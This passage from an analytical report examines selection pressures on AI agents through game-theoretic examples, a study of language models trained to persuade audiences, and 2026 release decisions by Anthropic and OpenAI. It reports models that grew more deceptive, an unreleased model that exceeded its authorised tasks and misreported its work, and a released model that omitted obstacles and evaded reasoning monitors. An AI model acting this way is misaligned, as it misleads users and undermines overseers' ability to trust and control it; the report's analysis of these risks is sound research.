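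Rana and Singh list benchmarks, engagement and market performance among the selection pressures on AI agents. Developers do use benchmarks to sell their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it announced that the model had beaten rival Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark for professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

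A developer's influence on the rules need not weaken them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists policy advocacy among the ways the company will promote its safety recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether each leading developer has made an adequate case for safety.

In a market, unlike in the coded games, winning brings in money that the developer can spend on changing what wins next time. A winning tag player changed the opponents that later players met, but it couldn't change how Reynolds counted the steps.

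### Why many authors need not mean less control

The argument that markets must be worse has three premises:

1. A single designer with fixed payoffs can fail to get the intended result.
2. A market has many authors, and its payoffs change.
3. Adding authors or changing the payoffs makes control harder.

Premise 1 is true of some games and false of others. KataGo kept a serious weakness even though its payoff rule was correct. In this report's Hawk-Dove example, however, a fixed fine of more than 1 point eliminates Hawks whatever their starting share. Premise 2 is true. Premise 3 is false as a general rule.

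Suppose the agents in the Hawk-Dove game meet while working for five large buyers, each of which accounts for a fifth of all encounters. Three of the buyers fine a Hawk 1 point per encounter, and the other two don't. Because fitness is an average over encounters, the result depends only on the average fine, which is 0.6. The population settles at (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20 percent Hawks, just as it would if a single author had written a fine of 0.6 into the payoff table. Having several authors set the payoffs does not make the result harder to calculate, as long as each author's payoffs stay fixed.

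When several buyers set the payoffs, each has less power. A buyer acting alone would have to fine Hawks 5 points per encounter to get rid of them, because four fifths of their encounters take place elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that agents can't choose whom they work for. If Hawks can move to the two lenient buyers, they can avoid the fines.

How vetoes are arranged matters more than how many people have one. Suppose a dangerous model needs approval from both its developer and an outside inspector, and each wrongly approves one such model in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets through. If instead 20 developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding it back, the chance that at least one releases it is 88 percent.

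Changing payoffs can also help a designer keep control. The adjustable fine, for example, works even if the designer doesn't know how costly an injury is. The same can't be assumed when payoffs change because the winners want them to. Markets may well be harder to control than coded games, but anyone who claims this has to show which kind of change is happening. The experiments can't show that, because their payoffs didn't change.

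### Scarcity can favour Doves

The finding that a population can reshape what is fit does not support Hendrycks's prediction that competition will select selfish AIs, because the reshaping can favour either selfish or unselfish behaviour. In the running example, once Hawks are common, selection favours the peaceful type because earlier selection made it scarce.

Rarity could also be an advantage in a market. If most AI agents exaggerated what they could do, customers might pay extra for an honest one. This would work only if customers could tell which agents were honest and the other payoffs allowed it. Doves, for example, never do better than Hawks, however rare they are, when an injury lowers the payoff by only 1.

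Hawks also do better when they are rare, which is why the original payoffs lead to an even mix. This kind of equilibrium would be bad if a trait did serious harm even in a small minority of AIs, because the trait would persist.

### Models trained to win customers and voters

What a market favours therefore depends on what buyers reward and what they can check. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open-weight language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

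In the sales task, training worked like this:

1. The model read a real product description and wrote two pitches for the product.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model with different personal backgrounds, read both pitches. Each explained its thoughts and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model to imitate the pitch that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it.
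4. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' thoughts.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained original on products, candidates and stories that neither had seen in training. A separate language model, whose accuracy they checked against human judgements, compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims. These are the results for the second version of the method:

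| Model and task | Win rate above 50% | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, sales** | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Qwen, sales** | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Llama, elections** | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Qwen, elections** | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Llama, social media** | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| **Qwen, social media** | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

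One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Both had been instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou tested two models on five measures of harm, including populist rhetoric and the encouragement of harmful behaviour, and harm increased in nine of the ten combinations.

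The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. It also pairs an election gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. The 188.6 percent increase in disinformation does come from a single run, but the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent.

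The results also don't show that deception caused the gains. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while hardly gaining any customers, and Llama's social media posts gained readers while becoming more accurate. Both deception and success could have come from something else that training changed, such as a more vivid style. The gains seem real, because people chose the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times out of 925 when El and Zou showed them pairs of sales pitches.

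#### Whether the rule or the rivals are to blame

El and Zou's experiment involved very little competition between sellers, although they describe their findings as a possible race to the bottom and their title refers to Moloch, a name some writers use for competition that leaves everyone worse off. In training, each pitch competed only with another pitch from the same model, and no population of competing sellers evolved. The customers also never learned from experience.

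Misspecification is the more likely explanation. The simulated customers chose based only on the two messages, so a sales agent was not penalized for false claims that made its product sound better. A monopolist that trained its sales agent to make more appealing pitches would have given the agent much the same incentive to make such claims.

Rivals might still matter, because a claim about silicone could help a pitch win against one that doesn't mention the material but make no difference against one that makes the same claim. The frozen-opponent test could settle this by taking pairs of pitches that differ only in one false claim and setting them against honest rivals, deceptive rivals and rivals written by people. If the false claim helped against all of them, the problem would be how customers choose. El and Zou didn't run such a test.

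Competition between companies could also push them to train their models in this way, but the experiment assumes this pressure and doesn't measure it. The experiment is evidence for Hendrycks's claim that customers can reward harmful traits, and this doesn't require assuming that populations change which traits are fit.

### A fine that lapses when Hawks are common

If the problem is what buyers reward, legislators can try to correct it. El and Zou point out that US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. The argument that regulators stay in control if they keep the rules fixed assumes both that fixed payoffs give control and that regulators can keep a market's payoffs fixed.

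The assumption about fixed payoffs is too strong, because a fixed table in the Stag Hunt leads to two very different results depending on the starting population. The assumption about regulators wrongly equates a law with a payoff. A law's wording can stay the same while its effect on violators changes with their number.

Suppose a law fines Hawks 1.2 points per encounter, but the regulator enforces it only while Hawks make up less than 20 percent of the population. Perhaps above that level Hawks earn enough to block enforcement. With *x* as the share of Hawks, their lead over Doves is

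1 − 2*x* − 1.2 = −0.2 − 2*x* below 20 percent

1 − 2*x* from 20 percent upwards

| Share of Hawks | Fine in practice | Hawks' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 19% | 1.2 | −0.58 |
| 21% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under the replicator equation, Hawks die out if they start at 10 percent of the population, but rise to 50 percent if they start at 30 percent. If the regulator always enforced the fine, Hawks would disappear from either starting point. Making the fine larger wouldn't help the second population, because nobody in it pays the fine. The regulator would do better to enforce the existing fine just long enough to bring Hawks below 20 percent, after which the law as written would eliminate the rest.

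Selection climbs a potential here, but this potential has two peaks, one with no Hawks and one with 50 percent Hawks, and a valley between them at 20 percent. The regulator's target is only one of the peaks, and the market's history determines which one the population climbs. A defender of designer control could again call the whole arrangement a fixed rule, but that rule alone does not determine whether the population reaches the target.

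Whether the regulator succeeds depends on why enforcement weakens. Suppose the Hawks can't block the regulator, but it has a limited staff and can never collect more in fines than it does at 20 percent Hawks. That total is 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.24 per member of the population. At 30 percent Hawks, it comes to 0.8 for each Hawk, and their lead is 1 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.4. At 50 percent, it comes to 0.48 for each Hawk, and their lead is −0.48. Hawks are less fit than Doves at every share, so they disappear wherever the population starts. With these numbers, the regulator succeeds despite its limited staff, but it would fail if the Hawks could switch it off.

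The same reasoning applies to false advertising. Suppose a false claim brings a seller six extra sales, each worth 10 in profit, for every hundred pitches. The regulator catches one false pitch in a hundred and fines the seller 100. Over a hundred pitches, lying then gains the seller 60 and costs 100 in fines. If false claims become so common that the regulator catches only one in two hundred, the cost drops to 50 and lying becomes profitable.

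A narrower version of the argument does apply to markets. Regulators can keep a trait out of a market if their rule makes the trait unprofitable against every kind of rival, and if enforcement stays strong enough when the trait is common. Both conditions concern actual payoffs, so nobody can check them by reading the law.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to delay

Payoffs may matter even when people control which AIs are copied. The argument that they hardly matter starts from the fact that a trait spreads only if someone or something copies the AIs that have it. People who control the copying can therefore refuse, whatever the market would reward, but whether they do may depend on what they would lose by refusing. Boudry, who relies on human control of copying in his reply to Hendrycks, doesn't dismiss payoffs. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that everything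 depends on both the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

Two decisions from 2026 show how companies use this power. The first came in February, when Anthropic changed the policy it uses to decide whether to develop and release models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had earlier committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version drops this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the change by saying one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

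Anthropic gives a more careful version of this reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises for "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. A working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

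| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument** | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
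| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Some press accounts reduced this to a promise to pause only when Anthropic is ahead, which leaves out the promise to keep up with careful competitors. The important gap is that the appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay in a close race where at least one competitor can't show that its models are safe.

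Anthropic's restraint therefore depends on what the other developers are like, much as a Hawk's fitness depends on the other players. If two evenly matched developers both adopt this policy, each has to keep up with the other when both have strong safeguards and can prove it, but neither has to wait when both lack them. Either situation can sustain itself, like the two outcomes of the Stag Hunt. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because it hopes such commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers also invest in visibly demonstrating safety.

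This is good evidence that competition can change how a company plans to use its veto, since Anthropic itself cites competition as a reason for giving up its promise to pause. Anthropic kept the power to pause, however, and the change isn't evidence that competition led it to release a more dangerous model.

Anthropic also kept the power to revise the promise. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, including four after the February rewrite, and still has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic therefore competes in this market and also sets some of its own payoffs, which no evolving program in the coded games did.

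### The model OpenAI did not release

The second decision went the other way when OpenAI, in late September 2026, cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

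OpenAI used its veto on safety grounds despite intense competition, which counts against the strongest version of Hendrycks's argument, that competition determines what companies choose. The decision would be stronger evidence if customers had wanted the trait OpenAI rejected. But few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so safety and commercial interest partly coincided.

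Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stop early, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If persistence and overstepping tend to occur together, buyers who reward persistence may also press developers to accept some overstepping.

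Cancelling a release removes one version of a model but leaves that pressure in place. OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

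OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, covers the new Astra and a smaller model, Sol. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of whether they behave as intended, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

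Leaving out obstacles is the same general kind of problem as the misreporting that was one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. The new models were compared with GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from these findings whether they improve on GPT-6.1. The findings do show that a company can reject one model over a fault and then release another that is worse than its last public model in a related way.

Control of copying mattered in this case, since the public never got GPT-6.1 Astra. But what the market would reward also influenced what OpenAI tried to build next, how soon it wanted to release it and which faults it was willing to accept.

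### What keeps institutions responsive to people

So far, humans have set market payoffs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if human influence shrinks. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work to keep running. That need gives institutions a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content even when nobody votes on it.

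AI could weaken people's influence over both the state and the market. A state that no longer needs human workers or soldiers has less to lose by ignoring them, and people who earn less have less influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through ordinary trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile AI, and that it could end in catastrophe.

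The example with the five buyers shows how this might work in a market. Suppose human buyers fine Hawks 1 point per encounter and AI buying agents don't fine them. If human buyers account for 60 percent of encounters, the average fine is 0.6 and the population settles at 20 percent Hawks. If the human share drops to 20 percent, the average fine falls to 0.2 and Hawks rise to 40 percent, even though the rules, their enforcement and the human buyers' strictness haven't changed.

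This affects all three arguments about markets. People might keep a formal veto over the copying of AIs but find it very hard to use, because they depend on systems that the AIs run. A regulator might keep the same law while the officials, firms and voters who used to support it lose influence.

The argument rests on plausible but unmeasured steps, several of which could fail. Human buyers could insist that their AI agents apply the buyers' own standards, in which case Hawks would gain nothing from the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A gradual loss leaves people time to notice and react while they still have some power. OpenAI's pause in training shows that a developer can interrupt its own progress, although the pause was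 brief. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could prevent the outcome, but expect this to take international coordination, extensive regulation and much new research.

### Thresholds for AIs that can evolve

A regulator who wants to act before a trait becomes common needs to know what to look for. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess whether an AI agent and the software around it form a working evolutionary loop. Their assessment covers five properties:

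1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
2. Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models.
4. Something selects among the variants, whether it is a reward, a benchmark, success in the market or the ability to evade detection.
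5. It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or the workflows of an institution.

They think such an assessment is becoming urgent. They cite, for example, Continual Harness, a system in which an agent can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run and combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model.

Developers of powerful agents would have to record which prompts, memories and model parts each version inherited. They could release an agent only if it met certain conditions. For example, it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, each variant would need a signature that the developer could revoke, and the agent would have to pass shutdown tests fixed in advance, including tests in conditions unlike its training.

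These conditions mostly protect the veto. A revocable signature lets someone stop a variant after release, and a record of descent shows which other variants have the same fault. The conditions have less influence on what the market rewards. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules, and their short letter contains no data on how much variation or persistence is too much.

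Their assessment would also miss some harms. El and Zou's models varied, passed on what they had learned and faced selection by an audience, but they couldn't copy themselves and had no access to the outside world. They would look fairly safe under the five properties, yet most became more deceptive because the people training them rewarded messages that an audience liked but couldn't check. A regulator would need a separate test of what the training rewards.
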